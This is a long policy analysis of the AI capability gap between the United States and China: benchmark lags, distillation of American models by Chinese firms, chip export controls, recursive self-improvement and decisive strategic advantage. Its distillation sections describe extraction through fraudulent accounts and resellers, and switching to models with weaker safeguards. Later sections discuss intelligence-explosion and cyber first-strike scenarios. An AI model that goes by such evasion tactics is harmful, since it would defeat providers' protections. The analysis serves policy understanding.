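Even the wording of a test can affect a model's score. CAISI used instructions supplied by Z.ai to test GLM-5.2 on mathematics. Without them, the model's scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower, a drop larger than the gap between GLM-5.2 and the American models.

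Estimates for the same model also change over time. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6 in Epoch's data from the end of 2025 but 146.5 in its 2026 data. At the usual rate, that revision equals about a month and a half of progress.

Release dates probably make the American lead look too short. Anthropic's employees could use Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, but when Anthropic announced the model in April, it gave only selected organisations access. The public had to wait until June for Claude Fable 5, which had a similar level of ability, so dating that level by Fable's release would put it three and a half months late. To account for such delays, ChinaTalk adds about two months to the American lead, which would turn seven months into nine. It sees evidence that Chinese companies tend to release their models quickly.

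The estimated lag depends heavily on the date from which an American model is counted. Epoch counts OpenAI's o3 from its release in April 2025, but OpenAI had first presented it in December 2024. In December 2025, DeepSeek-V3.2 still scored slightly lower than o3, seven and a half months after o3's release and more than eleven months after its first presentation. The released version may have been better than the one first presented, so the true lag could lie between these figures.

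These lags also do not reflect price. GLM-5.3 cost $0.68 per task on the Artificial Analysis index, while Claude Opus 5 cost $2.34 and scored only 3 points higher. A user with a fixed budget might get more work out of the Chinese model even though it is months behind.

All of these lags were measured after the fact, so a government that wants to know how long it will have a capability to itself needs a forecast. scaling01 extended the Chinese trend on Epoch's index and expected a Chinese model to match Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it, with a range of about nine to 14 months. The 11-month lag is more than twice the one measured for Kimi K3. In December 2026, eight months after the announcement, 80,000 Hours still expected a Chinese equivalent within months.

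## How a trailing country catches up, and what slows it

Since 2023 Chinese developers have stayed within about 14 months of American ones, with far fewer advanced chips. Chinese developers can learn from what American companies publish, train their models on the outputs of American models, steal files, hire people who know how the work is done, or make the same discoveries themselves. American companies can close some of these channels much more easily than others.

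### Published research and open-weight models

In 2017, researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, and Chinese developers could use it as soon as American ones could. Developers in a trailing country can use a paper like that to avoid repeating the experiments that failed. But American companies have become more secretive about their best models. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 did not disclose the model's size or its training data.

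An open-weight model gives a follower the capability as well as the idea. The Chinese company 01.AI trained its own parameters for Yi-34B in 2023 but used the architecture of Llama, an open-weight model from Meta. Most of the best open-weight models now come from China, so they probably spread advances among Chinese companies more than they bring them from the United States. DeepSeek, for example, published both the parameters of R1 and an account of its training method in January 2025. Chow credits algorithmic improvements and a strategy of "fast following" with reducing the American lead from years to months.

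### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. It sends the stronger model many questions, discards the bad answers, and trains its own model to produce text like the answers it kept. Answers that include the reasoning are especially valuable because the weaker model learns the steps as well as the result. The stronger model can also grade the weaker one's attempts, which is cheaper than paying people to do it.

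Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, can work with a small set of examples. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and built 10,750 training examples for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Reuters found this case in a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, published in The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. The researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs. A follower that only imitates a stronger model can come close to it but has no obvious way to overtake it.

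Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute is about competitors who distil those models without permission. *Are China’s ‘AI tigers’ cheating?* (Liu, 2026) quotes a February 2026 OpenAI memo to Congress that accuses DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American models. Later that month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In April the White House accused mostly China-based actors of "industrial-scale campaigns", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported much larger numbers.

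| Developer | Exchanges with Claude, February report | Exchanges with Claude, September report | Period of the September figure | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not named | 151 million | May to July 2026 | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | not named | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
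| Xiaomi | not named | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no figure | | |

These counts measure how much Chinese companies used Claude, not how much their models improved. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers, and that Alibaba also used Claude for ordinary research. Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's records. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. It has also long favoured chip controls, and it argues that the findings support them because distillation on this scale requires advanced chips.

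The American government backed the accusations in September, when the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory on Chinese distillation. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how they develop models. The agencies also objected that DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million left out the cost of acquiring data this way. They said the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, but did not claim it directed them.

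Moonshot has denied that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance and credits its own changes to the model's architecture. DeepSeek's researchers said in 2025 that they had not trained R1 on reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, though the web pages they used might have contained some AI-written text. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy dismissed the joint advisory as an attack on China's progress. In talks with American officials in July 2026, Chinese regulators defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft.

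Sources still disagree about how much of China's progress comes from distillation. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Training the same model with and without answers from American models and comparing the results would settle this, but neither side has published such a test.

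### Defences against distillation

In September 2025, Anthropic barred companies that were more than half Chinese-owned, wherever they operated, according to CNA's *AI giant Anthropic expands restrictions on Chinese entities*. Buyers could still get around the ban by using resellers and false identities. Anthropic has since begun to summarise Claude's reasoning instead of showing it in full, demand proof of identity from suspicious customers, and block requests that look like attempts at extraction. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that Anthropic announced in October 2026 that distillers were obtaining between a tenth and a hundredth as much of Claude's reasoning as before.

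That figure comes from Anthropic's own evaluations. The company admits that it does not know how long the defences will hold, according to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*. The defences also inconvenience honest customers, some of whom have had to rewrite their software. Toner (2026), in testimony to the Senate, described this as a trade-off between preventing misuse and keeping products easy to use.

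A distiller can also switch to a less protected model. Z.ai gave up trying to extract cyber skills from Anthropic's Fable and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, because its employees thought those models had weaker safeguards. By December many Chinese developers had switched to Google's Gemini, according to The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down*. One company's defences therefore help the American lead only to the extent that its model is better than the best unprotected one. If Anthropic's best model is well protected and Google's is not, Chinese developers can still distil from a model at Google's level.

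### Theft, researchers and independent discovery

A stolen model with 3 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take up three terabytes and fit on one hard drive. Chinese hackers took more than 16 times as much data in their thefts of American military designs. But the 2026 accusations from companies and agencies were that Chinese firms had collected models' outputs, not stolen their parameters. Mahmood also warned a House committee in April 2026 about older methods of economic theft and espionage. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing, for China's benefit, trade secrets about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres. Unlike a stolen model file, such secrets can help a follower build its next model.

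Researchers who change countries take their tacit knowledge with them. Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, and Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, both returned to China from the United States. Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, thinks such examples are misleading. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Leading Chinese companies pay about an eighth as much as American ones, and their shortage of computing power gives researchers less freedom to try new ideas.

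These figures are good evidence against a mass return to China, but weaker evidence of how fast ideas spread, since one well-placed person may be enough to pass on a method. China also needs returnees less than it used to. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston found in 2025 that more than half of the researchers behind DeepSeek's papers had never left China to study or work.

A follower can also make discoveries of its own, and its task is easier than the leader's was because it knows that a solution exists. When OpenAI presented o1 in September 2024, it hid most of the model's reasoning but still showed that training a model to reason at length worked. DeepSeek released R1 four months later. ByteDance provides some evidence of how a company progresses without distillation. *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company's founder, Zhang Yiming,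 barred researchers from distilling rivals' models and accepted that progress would be slower. Neither Anthropic nor the American agencies accused ByteDance of distillation. ByteDance also made none of the record-setting Chinese models in Epoch's data on the lag, while Anthropic has accused the developer of every such model since December 2025. This fits the view that distillation matters a great deal, but one company's record cannot rule out other explanations, such as different commercial priorities.

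Of these channels, only distillation needs continuing access to the leader's model. If a company keeps a model to itself, outsiders cannot collect its answers. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it does not offer to the public. An open-weight release also depends on the leader's choice, but the leader cannot take it back. Published papers, experienced researchers and independent work remain useful even if the leader withdraws its model from sale. Withholding a model may make theft more attractive, since a hacker can take a model that customers cannot use. It is also expensive, because the company loses the income from selling the model.

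### Falling compute needs

A follower does not need as much computing power as the leader used, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less. Suppose that the leader trains a model with an amount of compute C, and that the compute needed to reach this fixed level of ability becomes f times smaller each year. After t years a developer needs only C/f^t. A developer with one tenth of the leader's compute can therefore reach that level when f^t = 10, which means

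t = ln 10 ÷ ln f.

| Yearly fall in compute needed (f) | Whose estimate | Delay with a tenth of the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Ho and colleagues | 2.1 years |
| 6 | Epoch AI | 1.3 years |
| 16 | MIRI's Technical Governance Team, lower figure | 10 months |
| 60 | MIRI's Technical Governance Team, higher figure | 7 months |

The estimates differ because they measure different things. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) studied how well models predicted text between 2012 and 2023, and found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. Epoch's later estimate uses benchmark scores, which also reflect improvements that developers make after a model's initial training. The Technical Governance Team at MIRI, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, looked at how little compute latecomers needed to match scores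 that others had already reached. Latecomers can distil from stronger models and tune their own to familiar tests, so the higher figures probably include some borrowed progress and some overstatement. If American companies block distillation, f should fall for Chinese developers.

The formula also assumes that both developers know the same algorithms. If the follower learns of each improvement d years late, its delay becomes d + ln 10 ÷ ln f. With f = 6 and improvements that take six months to spread, the delay rises from 1.3 years to 1.8. It would grow further if the leader's AI systems began to make discoveries that the leader kept secret.

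The follower's compute also grows, which shortens the delay. If the compute needed falls by a factor of f each year and the follower's compute grows by a factor of g, a developer that starts with a tenth of the leader's compute has a delay of ln 10 ÷ ln(fg) years. With f and g both equal to 3, the delay is about one year. A delay of seven months, the average that Epoch measured for China, would require fg to be about 52, for example f = 13 and g = 4. Either compute needs are falling faster than the lower estimates suggest, or the leading Chinese developers train with more than a tenth of their American rivals' compute.

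### Controls on chips and rented computing power

The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but the rules have changed often. Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025) describes a much broader rule that the Biden administration announced in January 2025, with exemptions for certain allies. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, called the rule "unprecedented and misguided". The Trump administration stopped sales to China of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip, in April 2025. In May it announced that it would not enforce the Biden rule, and that summer it allowed H20 sales again. In December, Trump said he would permit sales of the stronger H200.

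Chinese companies could also rent chips they could not buy, because the controls covered hardware sales but not the use of data centres abroad. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that rented chips could provide a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. In November 2026 a former OpenAI researcher claimed that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies had developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States does not let Nvidia sell to China. Either renting or smuggling could explain this.

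Under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, suppliers need a licence to provide advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives a Chinese company access to more computing power than that of roughly 750 Nvidia H100 chips. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that linked data centres count together towards this limit, and that chips already installed abroad can come under the rule if their use changes. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Existing operators have 90 days to get permission, and officials will decide case by case, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

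The limit is low for a frontier developer but not for a small one. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3 in 2024, on a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. The same training would take about five months on 750 chips. Newer models are much larger. V3 had 671 billion parameters, while Z.ai designed its next flagship, GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion.

The formula gives a rough estimate of the rule's possible effect. If a developer that already trails loses a quarter of its compute, its delay grows by ln(4/3) ÷ ln f years, or about three months at f = 3 and less than one month at f = 60. A company that rents half its compute and loses all the compute it rents would fall a further two to eight months behind.

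The Chinese company Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5 in November but missed the date, according to anonymous sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Some reports, including one by Tom's Hardware, blame a lack of chips. The original Reuters account attributes the delay partly to better defences against distillation, and says the US chip rule could push the release into 2027. The rule took effect only in November, so it can hardly have caused most of a delay that was already under way.

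Moonshot depends more on rented chips. One source told Reuters that the company expects the usual six months between its major releases to become a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, and that Kimi K4 might not appear until about the middle of 2027. If new Chinese records came every year instead of every six months, but were as close to the frontier on release as before, China's average lag would rise by three months. Other Chinese companies will probably release models in between, so the effect on the country should be smaller. Moonshot is also looking for computing power in Europe.

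The defences against distillation improved in October and the chip rule followed in November, so we could not tell from a longer lag in 2027 which of them had caused it. The government may also enforce the rule unevenly. Since 2024, American officials had been investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company they suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) reports that Trump suggested his commerce secretary may have delayed restrictions on the company to avoid a "blow up" with China.

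### Huawei and the compute gap

In Epoch's data for May 2025, the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in known large AI clusters and China had 15 per cent. The data omit many clusters and classify data centres by location, so one in Malaysia counts as Malaysian even if a Chinese company rents it.

The gap in chip production is much wider. Chris McGuire, a former American official who favours export controls, estimated in *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025) that Huawei's entire 2026 output of AI chips would have about 4 per cent of the computing power of Nvidia's. Huawei's chips are also individually weaker. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia's Rubin R200 can do 25 times as many calculations per second when running a model as Huawei's coming Ascend 950DT. But Rubin has only twice as much memory and moves data in and out of it about five times as fast. Memory speed often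 determines how fast a model produces text, so in practice the gap may be well below 25 to one.

Chinese developers have had more success running models on Huawei's chips than training models on them. Lawfare reports that DeepSeek tried to train V4 on Huawei's Ascend chips, failed, and went back to Nvidia, which significantly delayed the release. DeepSeek still uses Huawei's chips to answer customers' questions. Training is harder because thousands of chips must work together for weeks, and one fault can interrupt them all. Cheap electricity lets China run less efficient chips, but Qian argues that it cannot make up for the shortage of advanced chips and memory.

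### Whether controls widen the lag or speed up substitution

Supporters of export controls expect them to keep China behind. Critics, including Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argue that the United States gains more by selling chips to China, and many of them fear that controls push China to build its own industry sooner. Controls can set China back at first and speed it up later. Suppose that without controls, China's computing power would double every year. Suppose also that controls cut it by a quarter at once but raise its growth to 2.3 times a year, because Chinese firms invest more in their own chips. For about two years, China would have less computing power than it would have had without controls, and after that it would have more.

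Some Chinese AI companies show signs of switching to domestic chips. DeepSeek is rewriting its software to work with Huawei's chips, and Moonshot plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using theirs for training. So far this is mainly evidence that Chinese companies want domestic chips, not that Chinese factories can make enough of them. ASML cannot sell those factories the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips. The Chinese government set up a large fund for its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the American controls, and in 2025 it discouraged companies from buying the H20 even after Washington allowed the sales. It would probably have pursued its own chips under a looser American policy too, though perhaps more slowly.

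For the next year or two, the reported delays and the weakness of Chinese chips make a longer lag more likely than a shorter one. The longer-term effect depends on how fast Chinese production grows, which nobody can yet measure well. An American government that expects the decisive period in AI to come by 2028 could reasonably accept faster substitution later in exchange for a wider lead now, but one that expects the competition to last for decades, as Ding does, has much less reason to do so.

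## Whether an AI lead could widen instead of closing

If American progress sped up, Chinese companies could keep matching every American model six months late and still fall further behind in what their models can do, because six months of faster progress makes a bigger difference in ability. Some writers expect recursive self-improvement to cause such a speed-up, and think whichever country is ahead when it begins could stay ahead permanently.

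### The argument for a permanent lead

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that whether the leading project gains a decisive strategic advantage depends largely on how long AI takes to get from human level to superintelligence. If it took days or weeks, the leader would probably finish before anyone else began. If it took decades, several projects would make the transition at the same time, and none would be likely to get far ahead. A transition of months or years could go either way.

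Aschenbrenner applied this reasoning to the United States and China. In *Situational Awareness* he warned that being months behind on AGI "could mean being permanently left behind". The argument has four steps:

1. AI systems take over the work of AI research.
2. Progress accelerates, because a developer can run far more automated researchers than it could ever hire, and each generation is better at the job.
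3. The leader goes through the acceleration first, so a gap of months becomes a large gap in ability.
4. The leader converts its better AI into lasting power, such as new weapons, before its rival has gone through the same acceleration.

Amadori and colleagues describe a stronger version, in which once AI does the research, the gap can only grow. In their account, AI would even relieve a shortage of computing power by designing better chips.

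Aschenbrenner illustrates the last step with the Gulf War of 1991, in which he estimates that the American-led coalition had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years over Iraq. The coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, which is at least ten years of progress per year. At ten years of progress per year, a six-month lead would be worth only five years, and a gap like the one in the Gulf War would require a lead of two to three years. For a six-month lead to be worth 20 years, military technology would have to advance 40 years every year.

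His claim that months could be decisive therefore depends on a faster scenario. He argues that in a rapid intelligence explosion, AI could advance from roughly human level to far beyond it within a few months, and that the more advanced AI might disable a rival's forces by hacking before anyone had built new weapons. He also argues that if China stole an automated AI researcher, it could start its own acceleration and overtake the United States by taking less care.

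### What a six-month lag is worth

Suppose the follower reaches every level of ability exactly six months after the leader. If ability doubles every four months, the leader is always 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, times as capable as the follower, even as both improve quickly.

The ratio does change if growth is *hyperbolic*, which means that it keeps speeding up and would reach infinity on a definite date. A simple formula is

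A = 1/(T − t),

where A is the leader's ability, t is the present and T is the date on which the formula gives infinity, with time in months. The follower has the ability that the leader had six months ago, 1/(T − t + 6), so the leader is ahead by a factor of

(T − t + 6)/(T − t) = 1 + 6/(T − t).

| Months before T | Leader's advantage with hyperbolic growth | Leader's advantage if ability doubles every four months |
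|---|---|---|
| 24 | 1.25 times | 2.8 times |
| 12 | 1.5 times | 2.8 times |
| 6 | 2 times | 2.8 times |
| 3 | 3 times | 2.8 times |
| 1 | 7 times | 2.8 times |

With hyperbolic growth, the follower drops from 80 per cent of the leader's ability to one seventh of it in under two years, even though it has not slowed down and is still exactly six months behind. Most of the drop comes in the last few months, so a government that watched only the ratio would get little warning.

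The two curves differ in how much a system's current ability speeds up its further improvement. A system that is twice as capable improves twice as fast under steady doubling and four times as fast on the hyperbolic curve.

A is an abstract quantity, so a ratio of 7 does not mean seven times as many weapons or correct answers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines ability as e (about 2.7) raised to the power of a model's score on Epoch's index. By that definition, a model six months and 7 points ahead would be about 1,100 times as able as its rival, even though both might score almost the same on an easy test. The table can show whether a lead is growing, but not whether it is big enough to matter.

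Nothing grows to infinity, so the curve would also stop before T, when developers ran short of chips, electricity, data or time for experiments. Suppose the leader hits such a limit one month before T, when it is seven times as capable as the follower, and the follower keeps moving along the curve. The leader would be four times as capable after three months and twice as capable after five, and the two would be equal after six. A government that foresaw its lead growing and then vanishing would have the strongest reason to act when the lead was largest.

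The lead would last only if the leader used it to gain a more durable advantage within those six months, or if the lag grew. The lag could grow because a country with more chips can run more automated researchers and may be able to keep their discoveries secret, though theft and distillation tend to shorten it.

### Whether the leader would be far enough ahead

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) objects that a state with very advanced AI might be able to dominate a rival that had only today's AI, but not one that was slightly behind. The paper illustrates this with numbered levels of AI capability. People who expect a decisive advantage seem to assume that at some level, AI defeats any rival one level lower. But a state might need level 30 to dominate a rival at level 15, and a rival at level 29 might still be safe.

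They give several reasons why a leader may struggle to open such a wide gap. If extra computing power and data bring less and less improvement, advancing the frontier is harder than catching up with it. On a five-level scale of computer security, only the highest level withstands a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state, and experts generally put AI companies at level two or three. They also cite Ding and Allan Dafoe, who doubt that a country could quickly turn better AI into military dominance, because military strength still depends largely on having many weapons.

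But an acceleration could carry the leader from level 15 to level 30 in six months, while its rival was still near level 15. Cunningham and colleagues also expect that rapid acceleration could turn small differences in technical skill between companies or countries into large differences in power. The objection is therefore strong if AI improves gradually, but much weaker if it improves explosively.

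Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that a state has a decisive advantage only if it controls its AI, and that an intelligence explosion makes losing control more likely because it leaves less time for caution. If they are right, the leader might not benefit from being far ahead, but the follower could still fall far behind. Their argument will persuade only readers who think such systems are hard to control.

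These doubts affect whether racing is worthwhile. The view that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum criticise gives a state 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither side races, 2 if both do and 0 if only its rival does. Racing is then the better choice whatever the rival does. They lower the value of both racing to 1, because of the risk of catastrophe, and the value of racing alone to 3, because the winner may not gain a decisive advantage. A state whose rival holds back then gains nothing by racing. But this result depends on racing alone being worth exactly as much as neither side racing. If the doubts lowered the value of racing alone only to 3.5, racing would again be the better choice whatever the rival did. They intend the numbers only as a ranking, and nobody knows the real values well enough to say which ranking is right.

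### What AI companies report

Most evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research comes from companies that sell AI. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports Anthropic's claim that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development as of August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Leads" means that Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In more than 90 per cent of the work, Claude at least does large parts under close direction. It does not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured.

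Anthropic built this index from its own records, including workplace Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that no standard method exists and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data, which could eventually make such figures easier to trust.

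Even if the 26 per cent is accurate, it measures the share of the work that Claude leads, not how fast research goes. If Claude did this share instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would be 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast. For a tenfold speed-up, AI would have to do 90 per cent of the work instantly. Anthropic has already run into this limit, which engineers call Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of Claude's code has become the bottleneck. The 1.35 figure probably understates the real speed-up, because Claude also helps with much of the work it does not lead.

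OpenAI announced in September 2026 that "according to our measurements" it had an automated research intern, meaning a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI also reported that AI agents did 3.1 workdays of work for each human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure measures how much work the company hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

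Staff surveys are even weaker evidence. Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, while technical workers in a separate survey by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimated their own gains at 1.4 to 2 times. METR (2026) also reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR criticised the survey's sample size and question wording, among other things, and faulted Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

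Outsiders can check whether models are improving faster. If the usual pace on Epoch's index doubled and stayed there, models would gain about 28 points a year instead of 14. Between November 2025 and April 2026, the pace rose to roughly 20 points a year, but this lasted only five months. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd judged that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress greatly.

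This test would show an acceleration only after it had begun. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that an intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect in advance or to rule out. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies and governments track other signs, such as the share of a company's research budget spent on capital.

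### Whether the feedback is strong enough

Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate how close AI research is to a *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which progress keeps speeding up even if developers stop adding staff and chips. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

(return to research) × (extra research effort per unit of AI ability) × (extra AI ability per unit of algorithmic efficiency) > 1.

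The return to research is the rate at which algorithms improve divided by the rate at which research effort grows. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1. When algorithms become e times as efficient, models gain about 6.5 points on Epoch's index. Each extra point must therefore make AI research at least 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent, more productive.

The estimate for recent progress is about 9 per cent per point. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If AI made engineers four times as productive by the time of its release, each point corresponded to a productivity gain of ln 4 ÷ 16, or about 9 per cent. AI would have had to make engineers nearly 12 times as productive over those 16 points to reach the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues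 think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

Cunningham and colleagues call their calculation rough, and its result depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. They assume threefold a year but also cite an estimate of tenfold. If the higher estimate is right and research effort still triples each year, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent estimate. But research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for AI coding grew 100-fold in six months. That growth also suggests that AI is becoming more useful in research, and Cunningham and colleagues think the feedback is getting stronger. Their result is fair evidence that AI research had not passed the threshold by September 2026, but it gives little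 reason to think that it won't soon.

An acceleration could also be narrow. AI may get much better at tasks with answers that are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics, but improve more slowly at messier work. A country might then be far ahead in designing algorithms but only slightly ahead in anything its army could use. Some accelerations would be brief. If two stages of training each use half of the computing power and AI eliminates the computing needed for one of them, training takes half as much computing power, but any further savings have to come from the other stage.

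Shortages of chips could hold back automated research too. By one estimate, OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its 2024 research computing on experiments and other work outside the final training of its models, and automated researchers would also need to run experiments. Some improvements to algorithms help mainly in very large training runs. Both favour the United States over China, because a country with few chips can run fewer experiments and gains less from a stolen algorithm that it cannot use at full scale.

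Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a similar threshold and also accounts for how long an improvement takes to produce a better successor. His number R compares the boost that better AI gives to research with the rate at which research gets harder. If R is above 1, a small gain grows with each development cycle, by at most a factor of R. With R at 1.5 and a six-month cycle, a small lead would take at least ten months to double. A leader could therefore be in a self-reinforcing acceleration without pulling away within a few months.

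Burtsev's simulations also show how strong the feedback must be for Bostrom's fastest case. Without any feedback, AI takes 72 years to get from AGI to superintelligence. In the strongest of his four scenarios it takes about five months, so a rival six months behind would not yet have reached AGI when the leader reached superintelligence. In the next strongest it takes 2.7 years, and both countries would be between AGI and superintelligence for most of that time. Burtsev chose these settings to illustrate the possibilities, so the results don't show which is likely.

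When he adds several developers, the result depends on how much they learn from each other. If laboratories keep their advances to themselves, the best one builds on its own and its lead grows. Developers that share improvements can accelerate as a group, even though none could alone. In either case, the acceleration ends if further discoveries become hard enough to find, unless a scientific breakthrough opens up new ones.

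The measured gap between American and Chinese models does not show which of these patterns applies. If American progress were accelerating and China stayed the same number of months behind, the gap on Epoch's index would grow in points. In the year before Kimi K3 came out, the gap did grow in points but not in months. Kimi K3 then narrowed it, which a single Chinese model would be unlikely to do if the United States had already begun to pull ahead permanently.

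## Whether a better model gives usable power over another state

A better AI model gives a state power over a rival only if the state can use it to hurt the rival, protect itself or win a concession. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) told a Senate subcommittee that AGI might suddenly produce a "wonder weapon" that gives its first owner a decisive advantage. His example, from a paper he wrote with his RAND colleague Joel Predd, is an AI so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer networks that it could deliver a "splendid first cyber strike". He asked the senators to imagine a model that could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 per cent in the profession.

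Mitre said only that this might happen, and his example is narrower than the phrase "wonder weapon" suggests. The strike he describes would stop the enemy from retaliating with a cyberattack, but a nuclear power would still have its missiles. Mitre also told the senators that adopting a new technology has historically mattered more than inventing it, which makes it less likely that the first country with AGI would automatically dominate.

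### Why nuclear weapons limit the advantage

James Fearon, whose work on commitment problems underlies the argument for acting early, doubts that AGI would give a state much power over a nuclear-armed rival. His chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, uses "AGI" for everything from current AI to superintelligence.

Before nuclear weapons, a state usually had to defeat an enemy's armed forces before it could destroy the cities behind them, so size and wealth mattered a lot. A nuclear state can destroy an enemy's cities even while it is losing on the battlefield. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and 7 per cent of America's, and its economy is tiny, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. The United States has thousands more warheads but has been unable to make North Korea give up its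 own. AGI that made the American economy or army much stronger would not change this.

Fearon compares wars between great powers before 1945 to wrestling matches, which the stronger side tends to win. He compares crises between nuclear powers to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker state can win such a crisis if it cares more about the outcome. To escape this competition in risk-taking, a state with AGI would have to destroy its rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could launch them, or stop nearly all of them from reaching their targets.

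A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers and bombers at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could test the whole operation in advance. If the rival has 100 launchers and the attacker wants a 95 per cent chance of destroying them all, each attack must have about a 99.95 per cent chance of success (0.95^(1/100)), assuming that the attacks succeed or fail independently. To be 95 per cent confident that its attacks are that reliable, the attacker would need about 5,800 consecutive realistic tests without a failure.

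The attacks might not be independent, because a single cyber operation against the rival's command network could affect every launcher at once. Fearon answers that the damage would be temporary, so the attacker would still need to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the network recovered. States already isolate much of their nuclear command systems from outside networks, and he thinks they could isolate them more thoroughly.

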